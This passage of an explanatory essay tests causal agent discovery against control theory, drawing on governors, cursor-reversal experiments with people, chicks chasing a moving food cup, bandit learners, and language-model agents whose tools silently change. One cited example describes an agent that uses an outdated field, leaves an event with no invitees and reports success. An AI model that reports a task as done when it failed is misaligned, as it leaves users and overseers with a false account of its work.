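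Other simulations gave similar results. When the reference value varied too, the output had a correlation of −0.002 with the error, its only direct cause, but its correlations with the reference and the disturbance were both about 0.72 in absolute value. In another simulation, Kennaway assumed that a researcher could not measure a tenth of the disturbance's variance. The sum of the measured disturbance and the output, which would otherwise have equalled q exactly, had a correlation of only 0.132 with q. Better control makes the variations in q smaller, so unmeasured influences swamp them more easily.

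Watt's governor fits this pattern less well. Its valve opening depends only on the present speed, so in the simplified model valve opening and speed have a correlation of exactly −1. In Kennaway's simulation closest to the governor, the correlation between output and controlled variable was −0.041, but he also varied the reference value, which accounted for nearly all the variation in the controlled variable. His argument is strongest for controllers that accumulate error, and for any controller whose errors are too small to measure.

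A discovery method that relied on pairwise correlations would link the disturbance directly to the output and leave out the controlled variable. More data would not help, because its correlations really are close to zero. Faster disturbances don't solve the problem either. When Kennaway made them vary ten times as fast as the loop could settle, the correlations changed, but the output was still uncorrelated with the variable that drove it.

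### Unrolling the loop

Because causal agent discovery requires an acyclic object-level graph, the modeller first has to unroll the governor's loop in time. With steps of one second, the result is a chain:

ω₀ → o₀ → ω₁ → o₁ → ω₂ → …

The speed at one moment sets the valve, and the valve affects the speed a second later. The graph's other arrows run from each speed to the next, because a heavy engine keeps turning, and from each load to the speed one second later (L₀ → ω₁, L₁ → ω₂). Every variable has its own mechanism, so an experimenter who halves the boiler pressure for a day changes the mechanisms of ω₁, ω₂ and all the later speeds together.

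Weinberger's 2023 paper unrolls the governor in a similar way and finds another violation of faithfulness. If the load in the simplified model rises to 14 for one second, the speed falls to 99, then recovers to 99.5 and 99.75 as the deviation halves each second. After ten seconds the deviation is about 0.002. A chain of arrows connects the load at the start with the speed 100 seconds later, but no realistic amount of data would show a correlation between them.

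He doesn't think this harms causal inference. A brief change in load is not a cause of the engine's long-run speed in any useful sense, and a researcher can use one model for the short run and another for the long run. Using two models works for a machine whose settling time is known, but it helps less with an animal in which nobody has yet identified a control loop, which is the situation that worries Kennaway.

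### Finding the arrows by breaking the loop

Leave-one-out discovery does not need faithfulness. In the comparisons below, the experimenter fixes all the other variables at their normal values, which are 100 for speed and 10 each for load and valve opening.

| What the experimenter changes | What the experimenter watches | Result | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed ω₁, from 100 to 98 | Valve o₁ | 10 becomes 14 | Yes |
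| Valve o₀, from 10 to 14 | Speed ω₁ | 100 becomes 101 | Yes |
| Load L₀, from 10 to 14 | Speed ω₁ | 100 becomes 99 | Yes |
| Load L₀, from 10 to 14 | Valve o₁ | Stays at 10 | No |

In a running engine, the load's effect on the speed is easy to miss because the governor offsets most of it by changing the steam. The governor can't do so here, because the experimenter has fixed the valve. The last comparison avoids the opposite mistake of inferring that the load directly affects the valve because load and valve opening rise and fall together in a running engine.

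In an appendix, Kenton and colleagues describe their causal graphs as "faithful by construction" because they define an arrow as present wherever one variable's equation depends on another variable. Data from a running governor would still violate faithfulness in Kennaway's sense, and their method avoids the problem only because it compares distributions under interventions.

The drawback is that the experimenter never sees the governor control the speed, because each comparison fixes at least one variable in the loop. Fixing the speed also means overpowering the governor, with the risks that Kennaway describes. The disturbance test leaves the loop running, provided that the disturbance is neither too large nor too fast for the governor to handle.

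The difference matters if somebody has connected the linkage the wrong way round, so that the valve closes when the engine slows down. The rule becomes o = 10 − 2(100 − ω). Every arrow in the unrolled graph stays the same, because the speed still affects the valve and the valve still affects the speed. But a deviation of 1 now grows to 1.5 after one second and 2.25 after two, until the engine stalls or runs away. The experimenter could detect the fault from the measurements behind the graph by noting the direction of each effect and working out their combined result, but the disturbance test only requires connecting one more loom.

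Leave-one-out discovery has the advantage when a device senses the load directly and opens the valve before the engine can slow down. This device could keep the speed steady when somebody connects a loom, so an experimenter who disturbed only the load might mistake it for a governor. But if the experimenter held the speed fixed, changing the load would still move this device's valve and would not move the valve on Watt's governor.

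## People and animals whose actions start to work differently

The thermostat with the reversed heater chilled the room because it kept following a rule that no longer worked. In 1989, Marken and Powers gave people the same problem on a computer screen. Each participant used a mouse to keep a cursor aligned with a moving target. Occasionally the computer reversed the mouse's effect, so that moving the mouse right moved the cursor left.

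### Half a second of runaway

The cursor didn't jump when the computer reversed the mouse's effect, so nothing on the screen showed that anything had changed. Suppose the cursor's position is q = o + d, where o is the position of the mouse, and the reversal happens when the mouse is at 3. If the new equation is q = 6 − o + d, the cursor stays where it was. The slope has changed from 1 to −1, but because the intercept has changed too, the reversal has no visible effect until the mouse next moves.

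In *The Hierarchical Behavior of Perception*, Marken (1991) reports that the participant at first responded to each error in the wrong direction, which made the error larger and the mouse movements faster in turn. About half a second after the reversal, the participant abruptly reversed this response and the error shrank again. The error of a control model with a fixed rule grew in the same way, but the model never recovered. Powers gives the delay as 0.4 seconds in a 1995 note introducing a reprint of Bourbon and Powers's *Models and their worlds* (1993).

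The error grows exponentially because people move the mouse at a speed that depends on the error. In the simplest version of this rule,

o′ = g(r − q)

where o′ is the speed of the mouse and g is a constant. If the target and the disturbance are steady, the error e = r − q then changes at the rate

e′ = −kge

The error shrinks when k = 1 and grows at the same rate when k = −1. A person who normally halves an error every tenth of a second (an invented figure) would double it just as often after the reversal. An error of 1 millimetre would reach 16 millimetres after 0.4 seconds and about a metre after one second.

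Once the participant has recovered from the reversal, an error to the left produces the mouse movement that an error to the right used to produce. The participant has changed their decision rule, which the thermostat never did. But for the first half second the participant doesn't know about the reversal, so the reversal works as a post-policy intervention. An experimenter who recorded only the first 0.4 seconds would find no arrow from the cursor's mechanism to the participant's rule, and would put the participant in the same class as the thermostat.

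The half second is also a result of practice. *Levels of Control*, Mind Readings' online version of the task, comes with a warning that even people who track well will probably need a while to learn how to regain control. Marken's summary doesn't include the number of people in the original experiment or how many reversals each had already experienced.

### The crossover model

A reversal is easy to detect because the response changes direction. If the mouse only becomes half as effective, an experimenter has to measure the person's rule to tell whether it has changed.

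Engineers were studying this problem in the 1960s. In *Adaptive Dynamic Response Characteristics of the Human Operator in Simple Manual Control*, Young, Green and colleagues (1964) suddenly changed the gain or polarity of a device while people were using it in a tracking task. *Adaptive Manual Control* (Van Ham, 2021) also examines such sudden changes. It reviews this early work and Miller and Elkind's model of the decision process that follows a change.

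In the best-known result of the period, Duane McRuer and his colleagues found that when people were already used to a device, the rule they used to turn error into output depended on the device. According to Flach, in *Control with an Eye for Perception*, researchers had at first assumed that a human operator has one fixed rule, which they could measure once and use to predict performance with any aircraft or vehicle. McRuer, Graham and colleagues (1965), in *Human Pilot Dynamics in Compensatory Systems*, attribute the difficulty of describing pilots mathematically to their "enormously adaptive nature".

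What stayed the same was the combination of person and device. STI (2007), one of the two organisations behind the 1965 report, calls this regularity "McRuer's Law". In engineering notation the combination is approximately K/s near the crossover frequency, which is the frequency at which the loop gain equals 1. In plain terms, the cursor moves towards the target at a speed proportional to the error:

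q′ = K(r − q)

The law implies a different rule for each kind of device. The following table is for a target that stays still, and it leaves out the disturbance and the person's reaction time.

| What the handle sets | Equation for the cursor | Rule the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| The cursor's position | q = k·o | Move the handle at a speed of (K/k) × error |
| The cursor's speed | q′ = k·o | Hold the handle at (K/k) × error |
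| The cursor's acceleration | q″ = k·o | Hold the handle at (K/k) × the error's rate of change |

If k doubles, the person has to halve the multiplier K/k, and if the device itself changes from one row to another, the form of the rule has to change too.

People have to adapt because of their reaction time. At the crossover frequency, K/s delays a signal by a quarter of a cycle. Flach explains that a loop becomes unstable if the total delay there reaches half a cycle, so the person's own delay, τ, must use up less than the remaining quarter, which means Kτ < π/2. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, K must stay below about 7.9. If a pilot flies with K at 4 and the controls become three times as effective, keeping the old rule would raise K to 12, and each correction would overshoot by more than the last. Cutting the multiplier to a third of its old value would bring K back to 4. Flach attributes the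 oscillations that pilots sometimes cause in flight to a gain that is too high for the delays in the system.

### From error to output

McRuer's finding came from measuring the relation between error and output. If researchers had measured the relation between disturbance and output instead, the finding could have been a behavioural illusion. The earlier example of a person using a handle to oppose a disturbance of 10 units shows the difference.

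| Handle and rule | Output | Error | Output ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1, G = 99 | −9.9 | −0.1 | 99 |
| k = 0.5, G = 99 (same rule) | −19.6 | −0.198 | 99 |
| k = 0.5, G = 198 (adapted rule) | −19.8 | −0.1 | 198 |

The last two outputs are almost identical, although only one comes from a new rule. The ratio of output to error distinguishes them because it equals G for any value of k.

An unsteady hand distorts this ratio. If n stands for the movement that the person adds without any error to prompt it, the rule becomes o = Ge + n. With the reference at zero, solving this together with q = k·o + d gives

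e = −(d + kn)/(1 + kG)

o = (n − Gd)/(1 + kG)

The parts that come from the disturbance d have the ratio G. The parts that come from the unsteadiness n have the ratio −1/k, which depends only on the handle. When both are present, the experimenter measures a mixture. For example, if k is 1, G is 99 and d is 10, the ratio is 66 when n is 5 and 199 when n is −5. Without any disturbance, it would be −1 whatever the person's gain.

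Researchers in manual control deal with this by building the disturbance or the target's movement out of sine waves, each with its own frequency. They compare output and error only at those frequencies. Flach calls the output at all other frequencies the "remnant". Some unsteadiness also falls on the chosen frequencies, but it has no fixed relation to the sine waves and averages out over a long run. The resulting ratio of output to error describes the person's rule for any value of k.

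The measured rule can still change when the person's actual rule has not. Flach describes a model by Costello in which people follow the crossover model when errors are small but make abrupt, full-strength movements when errors are large. Someone with this two-part rule would appear to change rules whenever a device that was harder to control produced larger errors. The experimenter could test for this by comparing responses to errors of the same size and speed before and after the change.

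Another family of models comes close to Kenton and colleagues' idea of an agent. Flach explains that in the optimal control model, the operator has an internal model of the device and chooses the response that minimises a weighted sum of squared error and squared control velocity, in effect seeking the least error for the least effort. Whenever the device changes, such an operator adopts the best available rule. The model fits human data over a wider range of frequencies than the crossover model does, but it has more adjustable parameters. A good fit is therefore stronger evidence that people's rule depends on the device than that they optimise.

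### Chicks that chased their food away

Animals don't always manage what McRuer's pilots did. *An approach through the looking-glass* (Hershberger, 1986) reports a test of 40 hungry cockerel chicks in a straight alley 2.44 metres long. Whenever a chick moved, a motor moved a food cup in the same direction. The cup moved half as far as the chick for half of the chicks, so they could catch up with it by walking further than usual. For the others it moved twice as far. When one of these chicks walked 10 centimetres towards the cup, the cup moved 20 centimetres away, so the gap grew by 10. The chick could reach the food only by walking away from it, which made the cup follow and catch up.

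If the cup moves m centimetres away for each centimetre the chick walks towards it, the gap between them changes by m − 1 centimetres. This change is the feedback function k for the gap, and it is −1 in a normal alley, −0.5 for the control chicks and +1 for the experimental ones. The control chicks had the equivalent of a weak heater, and the experimental chicks the equivalent of a reversed one.

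Hershberger also varied how much of the scene moved. For some chicks, only the cup moved, along a transparent rail. The others walked inside a moving bottomless box with the cup fixed to its wall. Each of the four groups had 10 chicks, although one control chick died on the sixth day of testing.

The chicks had spent their first days in small, mostly dark cages, so they had little experience of walking. Before testing, they learned to eat from the cup while it stood still beside them. Testing lasted 10 days, with 10 trials a day. A trial was successful if the chick reached the cup within a minute. Each chick started 7.6 centimetres from the cup and, after four successes in a row, started farther away.

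| What moved | Distance compared with the chick's | k for the gap | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup only | Half | −0.5 | 99% |
| All visible surroundings | Half | −0.5 | 94% |
| Cup only | Twice | +1 | 35% |
| All visible surroundings | Twice | +1 | 22% |

Every chick with reversed feedback did worse than every chick in the matching control group. Some chicks chased the cup so fast that they slipped and fell, so a lack of effort doesn't explain this difference. Five of the ten chicks in the reversed surroundings never got beyond the nearest starting point and averaged fewer than one success a day.

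Hershberger presents the result as confirmation of Powers's theory that organisms achieve their intentions through negative feedback. In his account, the chick selects which object should loom larger in its view, and the difference between the intended and actual view determines how its legs move. When the environment reverses the feedback, the same arrangement drives the object away.

He also lists earlier reports of runaway behaviour in insects, fish, amphibians, rodents and humans, including Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt's 1950 work on insects. He finds them less compelling because they involved reflexes and because the researchers had altered the subjects' bodies, mechanically or surgically. These alterations also matter for causal agent discovery. Inverting a fly's view reverses its feedback, just as reversing the effect of its movements does. But if the eyes are part of the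 fly, the experimenter has changed the fly's own rule for how it moves in response to light. The runaway that follows is then the effect of the altered rule, and only a later recovery could show that the fly can revise that rule.

### What the chicks' failure means

At first sight, the chicks fail Kenton and colleagues' criterion, because most of them went on as before when their actions came to have a different effect. The success of the control chicks isn't evidence that chicks can meet the criterion, since only the reversal required a new rule. With k = −0.5, a chick can reach the cup by walking towards it until it arrives.

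An experimenter would have to exclude other explanations before concluding that the chicks' approach to food involves no agency. The simplest is that the chicks had too little time to adapt. Trials lasted an average of 0.87 minutes in the reversed surroundings and 0.80 minutes with the reversed cup, or about 87 and 80 minutes per chick in total. Hershberger concedes that self-reorganising systems of the kind the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby described in 1952 could in principle recover from a reversal. Powers's theory includes such processes and allows for chicks that would recover eventually if they "did not die first", so it is hard to refute by showing that chicks fail to recover. More training would be informative if the experimenter fixed its length in advance and looked for gradual improvement in each chick.

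Alternatively, the chicks may not have noticed the change. Causal agent discovery assumes that they did, but 100 trials do not guarantee it. To test this, an experimenter could let chicks choose between an alley with normal feedback and one with reversed feedback, giving the same amount of food in both so that food alone could not explain a preference. A chick that reliably chose the normal alley but still chased the cup in the reversed one would have detected the difference without being able to use it.

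After the final session, Hershberger switched the tracking device off and gave each chick 10 trials with a cup that stayed put. Every group succeeded in at least 96 per cent of these trials. A chick that had learned to walk away from food would have set off in the wrong direction, at least at first. The immediate success of the reversed groups suggests that they had kept the old rule of walking towards food and had not simply learned a new rule badly.

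The results for individual chicks complicate the verdict. When only the cup moved, a piece of glitter tape on the wall marked the point where chick and cup would meet. Nearly all the chicks in this group learned to walk to the tape, turn round and eat, and all but one succeeded four times in a row from the farthest starting point. Hershberger compares this to an ordinary detour, in which an animal heads for the end of a barrier to reach the food behind it. But the chicks then began to turn round too early, and once they faced the cup they chased it. Every chick in the group improved and then declined, and by the ninth day they were doing worse than the chicks whose whole surroundings moved.

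Chick No. 3, one of the chicks in the reversed surroundings, found a more durable method. It faced the wall and stepped sideways with its head up until a piece of tape above the cup was directly in front of it, then lowered its head and ate. It succeeded in 54 of its last 60 trials. If it lowered its head too soon, it chased the cup away like the others, but it soon gave up and went back to sidestepping. According to Hershberger, the apparatus reversed only what the chick saw. Its steps still felt normal, so it could walk by feel as long as it ignored the cup. He concludes that the chicks at best "reorganized their task, rather than themselves".

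In a causal model, this distinction depends on which variable represents the decision. If the decision is which way to walk given the position of a cup that the chick is looking at, the chick's rule did not adapt. If the decision is what to head for, the rule may have adapted, because the chicks with the reversed cup headed for the tape. Confirming this would require knowing what the control chicks headed for, which can't be determined from their paths because the cup and tape lay in the same direction. An experimenter could find out by moving the tape to the other side of the starting point.

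The chicks' later decline counts against the stronger assumption behind Theorem 1, that an agent always chooses the best rule, because they had a method that worked and gradually lost it. Hershberger suspects that approaching the tape conflicted with approaching the cup, and that the cup became more tempting as the chick got closer to the tape.

### A loop that adjusts another loop

Perceptual Control Theory uses a hierarchy of control loops to explain the difference between the person and the fixed-rule model. Powers, Clark and McFarland (1960) propose that each loop gets its reference value from a loop above it, and that controlling a lower variable serves to keep a higher one at its own reference value.

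Marken cites a demonstration of theirs that shows two levels of control. A participant holds one arm straight out while an experimenter presses lightly on the hand. The experimenter then gives a brief downward push, which is the signal to lower the arm as fast as possible. Participants always push upwards first and cannot suppress the movement, even though the experimenter pushed in the direction they wanted to go. Recordings of muscle activity show that the upward push is an active response and not elastic recoil. On Marken's account, a fast loop keeps the arm at its old position until a slower loop has changed the fast loop's reference value.

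In the arm demonstration, the higher loop changes r in o = G(r − q), as someone does when turning a thermostat's dial, and the rule can stay the same. But a person has to change the sign of G to regain control of a reversed cursor. Powers and Marken therefore gave their model a second level that reversed the first level's response when it detected a runaway. Powers reports in a note that the revised model again predicted behaviour correctly.

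In principle, a higher loop could produce the same result by changing only the reference, r. If the target is at zero, the normal rule is o = −Gq. If a higher loop kept setting r to 2q, twice the cursor's current error, the rule would become o = G(2q − q) = Gq, which is the reversed rule. Records of cursor and mouse movements could not distinguish the two arrangements. But the reference would have to change as fast as the cursor, and in the theory higher loops are slower than the loops they adjust.

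The evidence for this difference in speed is reasonably good. In *Motor Control as the Control of Perception*, Marken, Mansell and Khatib (2013) asked 16 students to watch an animated shape and press a mouse button whenever one feature, either the shape itself, its direction of motion or the order of its sizes, changed from its goal state. The response was the same in every case, so any difference in speed had to come from perception. The researchers analysed 14 students' results and found that they controlled the shape best when each frame lasted only 50 milliseconds. Control of the order of sizes did not improve significantly until frames lasted 450 milliseconds.

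Still, the students controlled these features one at a time, so the experiment doesn't show one loop adjusting another. The half-second delay after a reversal doesn't show this either, because a single system that took half a second to detect the reversal would produce the same delay. Marken himself warns that a plausible hierarchical description of behaviour does not prove that a hierarchy produces the behaviour.

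If a higher loop does change the rule, it should be possible to find out which variable it controls. The accounts differ on this. Marken's 1991 paper has the higher system control the relationship between mouse and cursor movements. In Mind Readings' demonstration it is the quality of control, and in Powers's note the second level senses a runaway. Two manipulations would help to distinguish these proposals:

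- The experimenter leaves the mouse normal but pushes the cursor away from the target at an accelerating rate. A system that senses only a growing error would reverse its response and make matters worse. A system that compares the mouse's movements with the cursor's would not.
- The experimenter reverses the mouse but secretly adds whatever disturbance keeps the cursor on target. The quality of control stays high, so a system that controls quality has nothing to correct until the help stops. A system that controls the relationship could respond earlier.

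A related experiment would test whether a person changes their rule for the sake of the change's effects, as Kenton and colleagues' second condition for a terminal edge requires. The computer would disconnect the mouse and play back a recorded runaway. A person who reversed their response to the error whether or not the mouse did anything would resemble the thermostat that keeps heating with the window open.

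The test for the controlled variable can thus be applied to the quality of control itself, with the reversal as the push. The fixed-rule model predicts that if nothing opposed the push, the error would run off the screen. In practised people the error soon returns to a small value because they change how they respond to errors. If covering the cursor prevented this recovery, the quality of control would have passed every step of the test. Similarly, McRuer's operators keep K roughly constant by changing their own multiplier when the device's k changes, so K behaves like a controlled variable.

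On this reading, adapting a decision rule is a kind of control, and Kenton and colleagues look for a second loop above the first in an agent. A sceptic can reply that the two-level model also follows a fixed rule. It reverses its response after a runaway, but it cannot adapt when the mouse starts to set the cursor's speed instead of its position. Powers regards a failure like this as a reason to improve the model, and another level might well fix it. But unless each new level also predicts something that researchers have not yet observed, adding levels can explain any adaptation after the fact.

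The sceptic's point applies to causal agent discovery too. Whether reversing the mouse changes the person's decision rule depends on what the rule takes as input. If the rule maps only the present error to the next movement, the reversal changes it. If its input is everything the person has seen and felt in the last few seconds, it may stay the same, because it may always have included "reverse when the mouse works backwards". An experimenter could test for a change in this wider rule by altering the mouse in a way the person has never met, such as making its effect depend on the cursor's colour, and comparing the person's first encounter with the hundredth.

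## Learning systems: when repeated disturbances become a mechanism change

People who use a reversed computer mouse for the hundredth time may follow a different rule from the one they followed at first, but an experimenter can only infer this from their movements. Some learning programs are simple enough that we can write down the rule and see how each experience changes it. Kenton and colleagues use one such program, a bandit algorithm, to show how a mechanised causal graph can arise from repeated play.

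### Two rounds of a bandit

In each round, the bandit algorithm chooses an option, called an arm, and receives a reward. Let X₁ and U₁ be the arm and the reward in the first round, and X₂ and U₂ those in the second. Each of the four variables has its own mechanism. The mechanism of a reward is a payment rule, which gives the reward for each arm, and the mechanism of a choice is a decision rule. Within a round, the choice affects the reward. The program learns because the first arm and the first reward both affect the second decision rule:

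X₁ → decision rule for X₂

U₁ → decision rule for X₂

These two arrows run from object-level variables to a mechanism, which a mechanised causal model doesn't allow. Algorithm 1 would stop with an error if given this graph. Kenton and colleagues therefore simplify the graph in two steps.

They begin by removing X₁ and U₁. The first payment rule used to affect the second decision rule by way of U₁, and now it does so directly. They then merge the two payment rules into one and the two decision rules into one, which leaves a single arrow between mechanisms:

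payment rule → decision rule

Kenton and colleagues mark this arrow as a terminal edge, because the reward affects nothing else in the graph. Algorithm 2 then labels the choice a decision and the reward a utility, and assigns both to one agent. (Removing the first round also leaves an arrow from the first decision rule to the second. After the merger it would run from the rule to itself, and the formalism excludes such loops.)

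An experimenter observes the merged decision rule by observing the rule for the second round, but intervenes on it by setting the rule in both rounds. The same is true of the payment rule, so an experimenter who changes the payments in only one round has not intervened on the merged payment rule.

In an invented example, arm A normally pays and arm B doesn't. The program starts with A, then stays with an arm that paid and switches from one that didn't. The experimenter can swap the two arms' payments in either round.

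| Payments swapped in | Second choice | Does the second choice pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither round | A | Yes |
| First round only | B | No |
| Second round only | A | No |
| Both rounds | B | Yes |

A swap in the first round alone makes the second choice worse, and a swap in the second round alone comes too late to affect it. The program responds to what its last choice earned, which is a good guide to what its next choice will earn only while the payment rule stays the same. The merged graph covers only the top and bottom rows, where both rounds have the same payment rule, so there the program seems to adapt to what its next choice will earn.

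### One altered reward and five

A more gradual learner separates a single change from a lasting one more clearly. Suppose arm A always pays 10 and arm B always pays 6. The learner stores an estimate for each arm, picks the arm with the higher estimate, and after each reward moves that arm's estimate a tenth of the way towards what it received:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward − old estimate)

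After long experience, the learner estimates A's reward at 10 and the other option's at 6, so it picks A. The experimenter then sets A's reward to zero, either for one round or for every round from then on.

| Rounds since the change began | Estimate for A, one reward altered | Estimate for A, every reward altered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 9.1 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 9.2 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 9.3 | 6.6 |
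| 5 | 9.3 | 5.9 |

The single missing reward lowers the estimate for A by 1, and the estimate then gradually rises back towards 10. It stays well above 6, so the learner keeps picking A. When every reward is missing, the estimate drops below 6 after the fifth round and the learner switches to B. The experimenter did the same thing to the first reward in both cases.

Kenton and colleagues base their rule for experiments on this difference. They imagine placing the mouse on the ice repeatedly, and assume that it can adapt its decision rule only from earlier episodes. A mechanism intervention is a change that applies in every episode. To find out how the decision rule responds, the experimenter waits until learning has settled and observes many episodes (strictly, an infinite number, as a footnote adds). An object-level intervention is a change in a single episode after learning has settled.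 The mouse cannot adapt to it, because its decision rule for that episode is already set.

The experimenter's physical action is therefore not enough to classify an intervention. Subtracting 10 from one reward disturbs a variable, while subtracting 10 in every round replaces the payment rule. In practice, the distinction is less sharp for a learner that never stops learning, because even one altered reward changes its estimates. The experimenter therefore has to measure the response to an object-level intervention within the altered episode, before the learner updates its estimates from that episode.

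Repeating a disturbance does not necessarily make the learner respond either. If A's payment is missing every tenth round, its average falls from 10 to 9. That is a lasting change to the payment rule, but A is still the better arm and the learner stays with it. Adding 3 to both arms' payments in every round would also leave A ahead.

### What awareness requires

The distinction between pre-policy and post-policy interventions depends on what the agent knows. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the mouse could become aware of a change by learning from repeated trials, and they note that we can tell a human about it. Neither route has to involve consciousness or understanding. Information about the change only has to reach whatever sets the decision rule before the experimenter reads the rule, and a bandit can "know" about a change only in this sense.

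On this account, awareness comes in degrees. After three missing rewards, the learner's estimate for A is 7.3, although A now yields nothing. The estimate reflects part of the change, but not enough to alter the learner's choice.

The learner's own choices can also prevent it from discovering a change. Suppose B's payment rises from 6 to 20 in every round, with A still at 10. The learner picks A because A has the higher estimate, so it never tries B and never discovers the increase. A second learner, identical except that it tries the other arm in one round out of ten, raises its estimate for B above 10 after four tries, or about 40 rounds. An experimenter who looked only at the final choices would find the arrow from the payment rule to the decision rule in the second learner but miss it in the first, even though both revise their estimates in the same way.

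A system that doesn't respond may therefore be unable to adapt or merely uninformed, which was the difficulty with Hershberger's chicks. One remedy is to measure detection separately from action. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) includes a task that does this. One of the rules of a simulated environment changes during play. The player has to press a button on noticing the change, with a penalty for pressing too early, and then identify the exact frame at which the rule changed.

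### Frozen weights and working memory

Most systems trained by reinforcement learning stop learning after training because their designers freeze the weights, the numerical parameters that determine what a neural network does with its input. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the learnt policy "in general" isn't an agent, because it won't adapt if its actions start to affect the world differently. They count the training process as an agent, because retraining in a changed environment would produce a different policy.

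The verdict is easy to accept for a policy without memory. If someone fixed the bandit's estimates at 10 and 6, it would always pick A, whatever reward A gave. But the verdict is qualified by "in general", and a system that learns as the bandit does may be an exception. The bandit's program uses the same update rule in every round, moving an estimate by a tenth, and only the stored estimates change. A network with frozen weights could do the same if it kept the estimates in a memory that lasted from one episode to the next.

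*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) demonstrates this with a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The researchers trained it on random problems with nine possible states, froze its weights, and tested it on a new task, crossing a three-by-three grid beside a cliff, where moves sometimes slip. It reached the goal in every episode and took an average of 0.06 steps more than the best possible policy, which averages 4.50. Its result matched, to two decimal places, that of SARSA, a standard learning algorithm that revises its estimate of each action's value after every step. The frozen weights evidently contained a learning procedure and not just a fixed set of answers.

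Similar methods work on robots. *VLRLA* (2026) keeps a robot's parameters fixed and gives it a record of past interactions, rewards and signals that an attempt has ended. This raised the success rate in simulation and in the real world. The results suggest that rewards kept from earlier episodes can inform later choices.

A language model's memory is usually its context, the text it receives each time it acts, which can include the results of its earlier actions. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares adaptation in context with adaptation in weights. Context has limited room, so storing some experiences leaves less room for others. Changes to weights persist and take up no room in the context, but updating weights takes substantial resources, and an update that helps with one task can harm performance on others. In a causal graph, the payment rule can influence the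 decision rule through either the context or the weights. An experimenter can tell which by waiting for the decision rule to change, clearing the context and reading the decision rule again. If the old decision rule returns, the adaptation was in the context.

So freezing the weights doesn't settle whether a system is an agent in Kenton and colleagues' sense. To find out, the experimenter has to change what the system's actions do and let it keep its memory over enough episodes to respond.

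### Tools that silently stop working

The experiment in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, July 2026) comes close to this design. Language models were given scheduling tasks and three groups of tools, each of which could do the job, but only one group was reliable at any time. The models worked in a harness, the software that passes their requests to tools and records the results, and had to discover the reliable group from the success or failure of each call. No message announced when the reliable group changed, and the tools' descriptions stayed the same.

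Group A was reliable for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. The run then split into three branches. Group A became reliable again in one, group C became reliable for the first time in another, and group B stayed reliable in the third, which was the control. Ye ran each model 16 times and counted a turn as complete if the model called at least one reliable tool, used the required supporting tools and avoided any action with unwanted side effects. The following figures are for the 25 turns after the split.

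| Model | B stays reliable (control) | A becomes reliable again | C becomes reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| mimo-v2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

All four models did worst when they had to move to a group that had never worked before. But these completion rates don't show how much the models' decision rules changed, because a model that called all three groups on every turn would complete every task in every branch without adapting.

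Part of gpt-5.5's success was of this kind. When C became reliable, gpt-5.5 sent only about a quarter of its calls to C, less than the third that an even split among the three groups would give. It still completed most tasks because it called all three groups in 51 per cent of turns. It did so in only 16 per cent of turns in the control branch, so the change in the tools did affect its behaviour, but it responded by spreading its calls more widely rather than committing to the group that worked.

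The other models settled on one routine more often than gpt-5.5 did. In about half of the periods after a change, deepseek-v4-pro called the same set of groups on every turn that used any groups. The figure was about two thirds for mimo-v2.5 and gemini-3.5-flash-lite, and 9 per cent for gpt-5.5.

Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had most recently succeeded and to change groups after a failure. The score is the product of the shares of calls that went to the reliable group after each change, so 1 means every such call was right. It rose from 0.14 to 0.86 for gpt-5.5 and from 0.38 to 0.74 for deepseek-v4-pro, but barely improved for the other two models, from 0.13 to 0.15 and from 0.25 to 0.32. Ye ran each model only eight times with the instruction, but the gains for the two stronger models are too large to dismiss.

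The weights were the same with and without the instruction, so the unit under test has to be the model together with its context and harness. This system keeps finding out which tools work, and nobody has to rewrite the instruction when the tools change. There is therefore less reason to credit the adaptation to the instruction's author than to credit a thermostat's purpose to its designers, even if the instruction supplied the adaptive rule ready-made.

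Memory can also make a system slower to adapt. *Experience Rot* (2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules an event and enters the participants in a field called "attendees". By the next request, the tool's definition lists "guests" instead, but the agent still fills in "attendees". The service saves the event with nobody invited and raises no error, and the agent reports success. An agent that hasn't done the earlier task reads the new definition and succeeds. Across the experiments, out-of-date experience cut the success rate to 23 per cent, far below that of agents with no experience.

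In this example the agent had information about the change in front of it but relied on the older information. This is strong evidence about how the agent handles a first encounter with a changed tool, but weaker evidence about what rule it would settle on, because it faced only one task after the change and the service never signalled a failure. A longer series of tasks in which users complained about the empty events would come closer to a mechanism intervention.

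*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, on a two-armed bandit task. One arm gave a reward in 80 per cent of trials and the other in 20 per cent, and these probabilities swapped at trial 50. Centaur moved away from the formerly better arm only weakly and erratically, and in some runs not at all, although its training data included a reversal task.

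Other recent tests reverse the relation between a situation and the right response. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) scores how well agents decide how strongly to intervene in a series of cases. Partway through, without notice, another factor replaces one of the relevant factors, and a second factor starts to count in the opposite direction. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), a language model answers "left" or "right" to four nonsense words, and the correct answers for all four flip every 15 to 32 trials. This is similar to a reversed mouse, except that the answer earns money instead of moving anything. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have reversed the movement controls of a frozen model, as Marken and Powers did with people, although this would be easy with a simulated robot.

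### Where an episode ends

Carey objected that somebody first has to divide the variables into object-level variables and mechanisms. Everitt replied, in the comments on Kenton and colleagues' plain-language account, that the bandit appendix shows how a natural division follows once we know the object-level variables of a repeated game. In the bandit, the object-level variables are the choices and rewards of each round, and the mechanisms include whatever stays the same between rounds or changes only through learning.

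The reply works when the rounds are obvious, as they are with slot machines. They aren't obvious in Ye's sessions, where 90 turns could be 90 short episodes or one long one.

| One episode is | The decision rule is | Can it change when a tool stops working? |
|---|---|---|
| A single turn | How the model answers a request, given the session so far | Yes, as results build up in the context |
| A whole session | How the model answers any possible sequence of requests and results | No, if nothing carries over to the next session |

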